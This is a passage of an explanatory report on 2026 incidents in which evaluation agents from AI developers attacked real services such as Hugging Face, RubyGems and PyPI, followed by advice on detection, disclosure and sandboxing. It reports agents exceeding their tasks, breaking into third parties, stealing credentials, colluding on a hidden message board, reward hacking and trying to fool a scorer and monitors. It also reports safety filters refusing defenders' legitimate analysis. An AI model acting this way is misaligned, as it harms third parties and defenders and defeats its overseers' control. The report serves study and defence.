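| Who could submit | Anyone who could publish on RubyGems | Anyone with an account |
| What ran | Scripts that a package's author supplied | Code in a dataset's loading steps or configuration |
| What was valuable | An internet connection, and nothing else that anyone has reported | Credentials, private datasets and source code |
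| Route out | The open web | At least Hugging Face's own public platform |
| Known result | Agents fetched public web pages | Agents entered several clusters and copied private data |

The work each service does is part of the explanation. RubyDoc turns public packages into public pages, so it has little need to hold secrets. Hugging Face stores both public and private datasets, and its workers had access to some of the private data. They also held credentials that gave access to much more than the datasets.

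The agents' assignments also differed. An agent that wanted a council's public records had what it needed once RubyDoc's server opened the page, so it had no reason to explore the server further. The agents at Hugging Face wanted files that somebody had deliberately made private, so every new credential brought them closer to those files.

An earlier episode supports this second explanation. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used one to set up a small application on the site that relayed web traffic. They used Hugging Face much as other agents had used RubyDoc two weeks before, as a convenient machine with an internet connection. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion, and it describes no break-in at Hugging Face that day. Hugging Face suffered little harm in May, when agents wanted web access, but a great deal in July, when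 agents wanted its private files.

But an operator can't assume that visitors want only web access. The agents on RubyGems had a harmless assignment and still tried to steal users' keys. If they had got a key to a popular package, the damage could have exceeded that at Hugging Face, because one bad release can reach thousands of other companies within hours.

The operator has some control over what the code can reach. During the July intrusion, agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing service whose business is running other people's code. They gained full control inside the customer's container and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal says the agents did not compromise its platform or the isolation between its customers.

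## Why the agents acted outside their tasks

OpenAI asked its agents to look things up and solve security exercises, and Anthropic asked Claude to break into fictional companies. Neither developer wanted its agents to attack real companies. There are four main explanations for why the agents did.

The agents may have mistaken the real internet for part of an exercise. They may have been reckless, continuing with the task even though they saw that outsiders could get hurt. They may have learned to cheat in training, where unintended shortcuts earned rewards. Or the fault may lie mainly with the people who built the tests, who left connections open and set impossible tasks.

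The remedy depends on why an agent acted outside its task. Accurate information should stop an agent with a false belief, but a reckless agent may ignore it. The explanations overlap, since a badly built test can create a false belief and training can make a model reckless.

### Anthropic's two verdicts

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. The prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, and a capture-the-flag task requires it to attack something. Such exercises often include realistic details, so those details aren't clear evidence that a target is real. Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for Claude to assume that what it found was a simulation.

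One incident never fit this account well. After failing to break into its fictional target, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked it instead. The model wrote in its reasoning that the website and its users were real.

In another incident, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's systems but stopped when it recognised that the company was real. Because this was the newest of the three models, Anthropic saw a possible sign that more advanced models behave better, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

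In September, Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models had behaved badly regardless of any faults in the tests. It said they had shown biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was Claude's own statements about them.

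The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The open connection explains how Claude could reach real companies, but not why it attacked them after seeing many signs that they were real. Anthropic changed its mind about why Claude attacked.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

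Anthropic's most detailed experiments concern the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The researchers took each result the model had received from its tools, showed it on its own to a separate copy of the model, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly read only about 1% of them as signs of the real internet. It had treated 72% as part of a simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%.

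The comparison is slightly imperfect because nobody asked Mythos 5 the question during the run. Leaving out the 27% makes little difference, since only about 1.5% of the remaining readings favoured the real internet. The copies also saw each result without its context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. This matters more, because even an unbiased reader would have given that statement some weight.

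If Mythos 5 started out 99% sure that it was in a simulation, and each real-looking result was three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, five independent results would multiply the odds that the internet was real by 243 and leave the model about 71% sure that it was. But the results weren't independent, because a good enough replica of the internet would produce all of them, so the model's stated belief was defensible only if such a replica was plausible. Mythos 5 never tested this systematically, even when its plan led it to search for cryptocurrency, which is an unlikely part of an exercise.

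The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by the 250th action and was near zero when the package went online, at around the 1,400th.

Its answers also depended on factors unrelated to the evidence. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it went back to expressing complete certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when asked to justify going ahead.

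Anthropic looked for doubts the model hadn't stated, using a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the description suggested that the environment was real. The descriptions can contain made-up content, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

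### Evidence that changed its words but not its actions

To find out what drove the behaviour, the researchers edited what the model had just seen at chosen points in the record and reran it from there. Adding signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package raised the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns, much the same as without the added signs. At an earlier point, when it was only exploring, it acted outside the sandbox in roughly 74% to 89% of reruns, whether the added signs pointed to a real system or a fake one.

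This is hard to explain if Mythos 5 attacked only because it falsely believed its targets were simulated. In that case, it should have attacked less often when it thought they might be real.

When the researchers added a line stating that a host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original way of uploading the package, but in 22% of reruns it still looked for a simulated place to upload it. The model seems to have treated any remaining doubt as permission to continue.

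In another experiment, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The reminder's effect depended heavily on how recently it had appeared.

| Model's turns since the reminder | Reruns that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model could evidently understand and follow the rule, but a few steps of its own work were enough to weaken the rule's effect. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. The experiments may exaggerate the effect somewhat, because each rerun started with harmful behaviour already under way. In the longer reruns, another Claude model also made up the tools' replies.

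### Different mistakes in the other incidents

Opus 4.7 mistakenly thought it had permission. When researchers asked, it said 89% of the time that it was dealing with a real company and 75% of the time that it had authorisation, which it assumed the organisers had arranged with the company. It acted against the real site in about 69% of unedited reruns, and in 67% when a record showed that the business was years old. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading pages or data. A direct prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

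That makes Opus 4.7 easier to correct than Mythos 5, but it was still careless. It questioned its authority in only 1.5% of reruns. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, it admitted every time that it had none.

The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and then reached the wrong conclusion. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of reruns. Its decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, was unusual. When researchers reran the model from the moment it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

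Even at this low rate, the model could become likely to stop over many actions. If every block of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. If the decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The faults in the test design were clearest when these models could no longer do their task. The research model's target had shut down automatically partway through the exercise. When researchers edited the model's instructions to let it end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up in every rerun within four turns of losing the target. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but the command didn't work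 because of another misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times, and during the run it also broke into a third party's system. A working way to end the task would probably have prevented this incident, and perhaps the research model's too.

### Rebuilding the situation for other models

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents and ran several models through them from the start. In a capture-the-flag exercise that models could not solve within the permitted systems, it counted severely harmful actions such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In a separate set of ordinary programming tasks, models could succeed only by testing or breaking the limits of a sandbox.

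| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behave much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but in the capture-the-flag exercise they behaved worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both of which had attacked real companies. Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than a stage in a steady improvement. The sandbox results show a clearer improvement over time. Anthropic's text describes Mythos 5 as the worst model there too, although its own chart shows Sonnet 4.6 doing worse.

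These percentages can't be used to predict how often a model would do harm in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. The models were also right that they were in a simulation. In every capture-the-flag run where a model took a severely harmful action, it had said that something about the situation was fake. In 24% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the computer systems were real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors.

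### Impossible tasks and learned shortcuts at OpenAI

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents that drew them away from their goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack a program through one specified flaw. In all of OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

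An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, but the benchmark's creators estimate that about 30 to 40% of the tasks are. If so, models could solve at most about 630 tasks as intended, but OpenAI's models had produced correct answers to 700. Either the estimate is too high or some of those answers came from shortcuts.

Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to test the limits of their sandbox and eventually join the message board. OpenAI had given some of them far larger budgets than its customers can use, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do.

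But many people have set computers impossible tasks without such results. OpenAI found that its models' training was part of the reason the agents acted outside their tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If a shortcut scores well, the model learns to take shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Another had to set a post's update time to a particular value on a practice website that offered no way to do this. It took administrative control of its machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

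OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs behind its research model, which did most of the hacking at Hugging Face. During one of those runs, the model also increasingly probed infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI has published a curve showing the increase, but not enough detail for outsiders to judge how common the behaviour was. The model had also learned to use unofficial channels to collaborate, probably as a side effect of being trained to work with other agents.

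In preliminary tests, using the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's coding product could cut the tendency to compromise systems outside the task by more than 99%, so training had not made the behaviour inevitable. OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

### What Anthropic found in its training

Anthropic has the most direct evidence that learned cheating can lead to this kind of attack. It tested models in a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident. None of the eight standard models carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed tasks carried it out in 38% of runs.

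The cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning is less clear. Mild forms, such as arguing that a forbidden action was technically allowed, fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training, so the rewards don't seem to have encouraged them. Many training tasks use simulated websites, and Anthropic suspects that this may teach its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

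Anthropic also now regrets releasing a version of Mythos 5 trained without tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and stopping. It had trained another version with some of these tasks, but it worried that they were making the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable. When Anthropic later trained a version on a wider set of such tasks, that version's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

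METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants developers to do research similar to this comparison after serious incidents. It suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic's result suggests that the missing tasks contributed to the problem, but the company has found no single cause.

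### An outside look at OpenAI's agents

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the Hugging Face attack. They took no payment, though OpenAI supplied the computing credits and could redact non-public information. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

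OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, but METR found that they had worked out how to generate the right answers within hours of setting up their main message board. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the investigators said that nearly all the agents' effort went into making their answers look legitimate.

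The scorer did not make this check, which the agents had inferred from a paper about the benchmark. So a false belief did play a part at OpenAI, but it was about the grading. METR believes the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting the answers they had generated.

It did not concern whether Hugging Face was a permitted target. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt, but METR says the instructions clearly limited agents to the specified flaw. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the agents active on the board when the attack began soon joined in.

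A few agents showed some restraint. One refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another stopped a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it judged that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). But in about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

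METR's evidence has some weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They found that Sol sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also had no access to the research model, and its training was outside the agreed scope.

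In September, Anthropic said it had signed an agreement with METR for a similar investigation of its own four incidents. The agreement gives METR an initial eight weeks, which can be extended, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR.

### Intent

Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that Claude had a goal beyond the assigned task, and OpenAI calls its agents' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. Neither company reports an agent that tried to spread for its own sake. Mythos 5 gained its first foothold at the security vendor by accident. It then deliberately used the leaked credentials, but still as part of its search for the hidden text.

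Pursuit of an assigned task explains the behaviour of OpenAI's agents less well. Some risked failing their own tasks, or gave up their remaining chance of success, to run experiments that would help the others. This was not part of their original task, but other agents on the message board asked for it, sometimes with considerable pressure. METR says that agents may have taken such requests as instructions. The behaviour looks more like a learned habit of cooperating with other agents, or of obeying them, than a plan to spread, but it isn't simply an attempt by each agent to maximise its own score.

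The agents also sought access deliberately when they thought it would be useful. METR used a model to classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 expressed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. In June, agents had set up a lasting administrator account on OpenAI's package server. An agent whose final goal is only a test score can therefore pursue a foothold as an intermediate goal.

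Some of the evidence that no agent had a deeper goal comes from what the models wrote in their reasoning, and Anthropic learned between July and September how misleading such statements can be. The models' actions are better evidence. Over runs of 10 to 34 hours, Claude kept returning to the hidden text and did nothing that would make sense only as an attempt to spread. But the agent had a task in every run, so these runs can't show what an agent with similar access would do without one.

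## How the incidents were detected and disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic had records of what their agents did and of much of the agents' reasoning, but outsiders were the first to notice trouble at RubyGems, Hugging Face and PyPI. None of those outsiders could tell at the time who was responsible.

| Case (2026) | Began | First noticed by | Responsible party identified | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
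| hackerbot-claw | 21 February | Unclear, though some targets caught it themselves | The account by 1 March, its owner never publicly | 1 March |
| RubyGems | 5 May, with the flood from 11 May | Mend.io, on 11 May | 11 September, by outside researchers | 12 May for the attack, 11 September for OpenAI's part |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July | 20 July, by OpenAI | 16 July for the intrusion, 21 July for OpenAI's part |
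| PyPI | 18 July | PyPI or a specialist in Vienna, within an hour | 24 July, by Anthropic | 30 July |

People discovered the hackerbot-claw campaign quickly because the account's pull requests and comments were public. StepSecurity published its findings on 1 March, the same date as Robinson's advisory. Datadog, which receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, used language models to help find the attacks on its own repositories. GitHub has since removed the account, according to InfoQ, but nobody has publicly named the person behind it.

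The public heard about the RubyGems attack within a day of the flood of packages but didn't learn of OpenAI's part in it for four months. RubyGems could see the packages and the accounts that uploaded them, but only OpenAI had records of the agents that wrote the packages.

### Break-ins that the victims missed

PyPI removed Claude's package quickly, but it could not see what happened on other people's machines, so it could not warn the vendor whose scanner had already leaked credentials. When Claude used those credentials to enter the vendor's database, the login was hard to distinguish from an employee's.

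On 27 July, Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered. It reached two, and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic has not said whether the security vendor was one of the two. The earliest incident was in April, so one organisation may have gone about three months without noticing. Claude mostly got in by simple means such as weak passwords, and companies with such basic weaknesses probably don't monitor their logs closely.

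### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic had not noticed the break-ins either. Before July, it usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the runs had finished. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names evaluations, especially those built by outside companies, as the gap in the company's earlier security work.

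Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance. Anthropic hasn't published the size of its samples.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to start a review on 23 July. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. It had identified all three incidents by Friday 24 July and contacted the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. The evidence had already been in its files, for months in the April case, but nobody had searched for it before the review.

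The review missed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic wanted to publish quickly, so it had an AI agent search the records, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR's investigation.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. It first filtered for simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that remained. Without the filter, even a very accurate reviewer would make too many mistakes. If Claude wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000, people would have to read about 48,000 false alarms from the full set, compared with 920 from the filtered set.

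The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring but not conclusive. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search. A model that reviews transcripts can also be misled by the reasoning in them. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

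### OpenAI's warning signs

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access, but the activity continued.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep (many connection attempts made to find which services respond) in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, whose agents were using an internal package server to post messages to one another and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before the alert, according to OpenAI's technical report.

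The agents kept using the server heavily until it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had full control of the server. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI reported the flaw to the server's developer on 6 July, resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and restored agents' internet access just after midnight on 8 July.

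The responders treated the problem as a compromised server and closed the flaw they had found. But the incident response leaders still didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, and the agents built a new one later on 8 July. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, another alert flagged unusual requests involving user identities, and OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. Attacks on OpenAI's own systems had triggered the alert, and OpenAI says those attacks did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI might therefore have taken longer to discover its role if its agents had attacked only outsiders.

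On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an intruder had stolen them. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the intrusion by making this request. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs these events from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

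### Why security and misbehaviour went separate ways

Responders found that the port sweep, which would normally suggest an intruder, came from a test of hacking skills. The alert probably looked less serious because such tests involve similar activity. The responders also needed to ask whether the agents had gone beyond the systems they were allowed to attack.

According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI said it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in publications such as system cards, the documents that accompany new models. It handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident because the attack had compromised both companies' systems, and disclosed it the day after making the connection. It saw the agents' posts on the German wiki as another example of misbehaviour it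 had already described in its research, and did not disclose them publicly.

The wiki shows why that division was hard to maintain. The agents' tip for getting round OpenAI's sandbox restrictions was both misbehaviour by a model and a security problem, and anyone could read it on the website. Someone at OpenAI probably knew about the posts nearly 11 weeks before the public did, judging by the June visits from the company's network.

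OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It is adding misaligned behaviour to its incident plan, with rules on which teams to involve, who can stop a run and who coordinates notices to affected parties.

### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face's systems record far more unusual events than its staff could investigate one by one, so it uses language models to sort the events and try to separate real threats from everyday noise. Hugging Face says it discovered the intrusion by connecting several of these events. One odd command might not have been strong evidence of an intrusion on a machine that routinely runs code from researchers' datasets.

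The system did not stop the agents from moving through several clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

Hugging Face investigated the intrusion by running AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says they did in hours what usually takes days. Speed mattered because the intruder might still have had working credentials, and the company needed to know which ones to replace.

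### The models that refused the work

Hugging Face had first tried commercial models, but the analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines.

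Hugging Face complained that the filters hindered the defenders while the attacker obeyed no usage policy. It advised other companies to test a suitable model and have it ready before they need it. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. In the comments on the announcement, one reader asked whether a firm without expensive hardware could do the same, and another replied that four small AI computers would be enough.

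The providers have good reasons for the filters. An attack log contains the attack itself, and a criminal can easily claim to be investigating one. Anthropic's filters, which are of the kind that frustrated Hugging Face, are meant to block work such as writing malware. Anthropic found that those on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the three incidents it announced in July, in which Claude attacked companies while running without such protection.

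Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures. A provider can reduce the conflict by verifying defenders' identities in advance and giving them a less restricted model. Anthropic already does this for some partners, but a company responding to a break-in has little time to apply, and a criminal could steal an approved account. Attackers can download GLM-5.2 too, so filters on commercial models protect the public only to the extent that those models are more useful for attacks than open ones.

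### Why an agent's package looks like ordinary malware

Claude's PyPI package collected credentials and sent them to an outside server, as much human-written malware does. It came from a new account with a throwaway email address, which is also normal for malware. The operator had no particular reason to suspect that the package was part of an AI company's safety test.

Public records give little help in attributing the incidents. OSV's *MAL-2026-8187* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, covers one of the RubyGems packages that Kitts and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's agents. Its summary describes the package only as malicious code, although the package's name begins with "oai".

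During the flood, RubyGems called it a denial-of-service attack, an attempt to overwhelm a site with traffic. Marty Haught of Ruby Central, the organisation behind the registry, called it a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign", according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack*. The Hacker News (2026) reported at the time that nobody knew who was behind it. In September, after OpenAI had confirmed its agents' involvement, RubyGems said it still couldn't tell who had written the packages, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*.

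The wiki's moderator had similar trouble identifying who was behind the edits. The agents used more than 3,700 names, and some, such as "OpenAIResearcher", pointed to the right company. But a spammer could have chosen the same names, and about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, where anyone can rent a machine.

Mistaking an AI agent for an ordinary criminal makes little practical difference at first, because the operator has to remove the package and replace any exposed credentials either way. It matters more later, when the operator tries to find out exactly what was taken. A criminal's victim can rarely do this, but an AI developer has a record of its agent's actions and can share the relevant parts. An operator that blames a criminal won't know to ask for that record.

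### What a useful notice contains

The affected operator needs facts it can act on before it needs an explanation of the model's behaviour. Judging by the 2026 cases, a good notice would contain:

- The exact times of the agent's activity, so that the operator can find it before old logs disappear.
- Traces to search for, such as package names, accounts and network addresses. Anthropic gave PyPI details of this kind, and a server name helped connect the two investigations at OpenAI and Hugging Face.
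- Which credentials the agent obtained, identified without repeating them in full, and whether it used them.
- What the agent read, copied, changed or deleted.
- Where any copies are now, including those in the developer's own records or on public sites.
- What the developer still doesn't know, and a named person who can answer questions.

The developer may have to correct the notice later. In July, Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials from a real company and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had also deleted records. A company that knew only about the theft might have replaced its credentials without checking its backups.

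### Late disclosure and the promises since

OpenAI's first announcement about Hugging Face drew criticism for its lack of detail. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted a much fuller account so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asked for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know whether the main agent knew about the hacking and how it had justified it. Hugging Face published its own technical timeline, 23 printed pages long, on 27 July, and OpenAI added seven bullet points the next day. OpenAI's later technical report and METR's investigation answered many of the critics' questions.

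The criticism of OpenAI's timing is harder to answer. According to Kitts and colleagues, OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible before the researchers published their findings. Willison sees two possible explanations, both bad. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs after two other incidents, or it knew and decided not to tell RubyGems. A milder possibility is that OpenAI's review hadn't reached RubyGems yet. The company said on 5 September that it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways. That would still be a slow response to a flood of packages that had closed a registry to new users for four days.

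The delay may have done lasting harm. The agents had tried to steal users' keys through a flaw in RubyGems, and by the time RubyGems published its advisory on the flaw, its logs no longer covered the attempt. If OpenAI had notified RubyGems promptly, RubyGems could have fixed the flaw sooner and checked whether any keys had leaked.

An early account of an incident is more likely to be wrong. Anthropic published its July report six days after identifying the incidents, and in September it withdrew its main conclusion about Claude's beliefs. It blamed the mistake partly on its wish to disclose quickly. A developer can avoid most of the conflict between speed and accuracy by sending the affected operators the basic facts at once and publishing its explanation later.

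Both companies have since promised to report more. Anthropic says it will regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. In September, OpenAI promised a framework within weeks for reporting misaligned behaviour, including cases that don't look like security incidents. It said neither it nor the industry had a standard for this, and that it was working on the question with dozens of government agencies.

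Outsiders will find it hard to check whether the companies keep these promises. Researchers uncovered the wiki posts and OpenAI's part in the RubyGems attack because the agents had left thousands of public traces. Claude's package was public too, but nothing in it showed that a scanner had leaked credentials or that Claude had used them.

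## Securing services that must run untrusted code

An operator can't rely on an AI developer to notice a misbehaving agent in time, so it has to limit what a stranger's code can do on its service. Sharma says StepSecurity's goal is for hostile code running in the sandbox to be "an observation, not an incident". Scanner vendors already follow several of the rules needed to limit such code, and each of the 2026 break-ins exploited a gap that one of these rules would close or narrow.

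### One submission's path through the service

The service should first store a submission without opening it. A small controller program, which also never opens submissions, then passes the file to a machine in a separate cloud account and network that contain only analysis machines. Unpacking should also happen inside the sandbox, because the dangerous flaw at FireEye was in a program that decoded files before they reached the virtual machine.

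Running the analysis machines in a separate account limits the damage if code escapes its sandbox and takes over the host. The code can attack other analysis machines, but not the company's customer database or build system. Hugging Face's workers, by contrast, had permissions that could be used to reach production machines and other clusters. With a separate account, the operator must patch and monitor a second environment. The link between the two environments also remains a weak point, so the controller should open every connection and accept none from the analysis side.

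The controller starts a new virtual machine for each job so that one submission can't read or alter another. This adds startup time to every job. Windows took about 25 seconds to start in pokiSEC, and the default run in Package Analysis lasts 10 seconds. With those figures, a machine would spend 71% of its time starting up, compared with about 2% for a micro-VM that starts in a quarter of a second. Micro-VMs mostly run Linux, though, so an operator that runs Windows malware usually needs full virtual machines and may have to start some in advance. Code can still escape through a flaw in the virtual-machine software, as GPT-5.6-Cyber did from an ordinary virtual machine in August.

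The virtual machine should hold no working credentials. The controller keeps the keys to the queue and the results database, and copies only the file into the virtual machine. If the job needs private data, as Hugging Face's dataset previews sometimes do, the controller can fetch the one dataset concerned and copy that in too. Hostile code inside the dataset can then read only data that its uploader already had. Copying a very large dataset takes time and storage, so the operator may prefer to supply a credential that can read only that dataset and expires when the job ends. A thief could still use this credential until it expires.

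A machine can have credentials even if nobody has stored any on it. Cloud providers run an identity service that issues each machine temporary credentials for the role its operator assigned, and often any program on the machine can request them. The operator should assign no role to analysis machines and block the guest's access to the service in case a colleague adds a role later. Monitoring software that depends on these credentials then has to run outside the guest. If a machine must have a role, limiting the role's permissions still helps. At Hugging Face, one agent obtained a machine's temporary credentials, but its attempts to list the cluster and read the stored secrets failed.

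The operator should block outgoing traffic by default, or answer it with simulated services, and enforce this outside the guest so that code that takes over the guest can't change the rules. A build service can provide a local copy of the packages builds normally download. Blocking traffic hinders malware analysts more, so they may open a real connection for selected samples if the machine holds nothing worth stealing. An allowed destination is still a risk if strangers can post there, as they could on Hugging Face's own platform.

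The controller should also collect the results from outside the guest, by recording network traffic, system calls and changes to the disk. If the guest wrote its own report to the database, it would need a key, and malware could falsify the report. Outside recordings don't always show what a program was trying to do, so analysts lose some detail. The results may also be hostile, because text from a package can exploit a flaw in the program that displays it or carry instructions for a language model that reviews it.

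Finally, the controller destroys the virtual machine and its disk. This prevents malware from persisting into the next job, but it also removes evidence, so the operator should keep the original file and any recordings made outside the machine. Destroying the machine doesn't revoke a copied key or remove anything the job left in shared storage.

The steps support one another. If 5% of an operator's machines wrongly hold a credential and 5% wrongly allow traffic to unknown destinations, only 0.25% would have both faults if the faults were independent. The real share is probably higher, because an operator that overlooks one fault is more likely to overlook the other. Operators can check for both at once with a test package and decoy credentials.

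### Build pipelines

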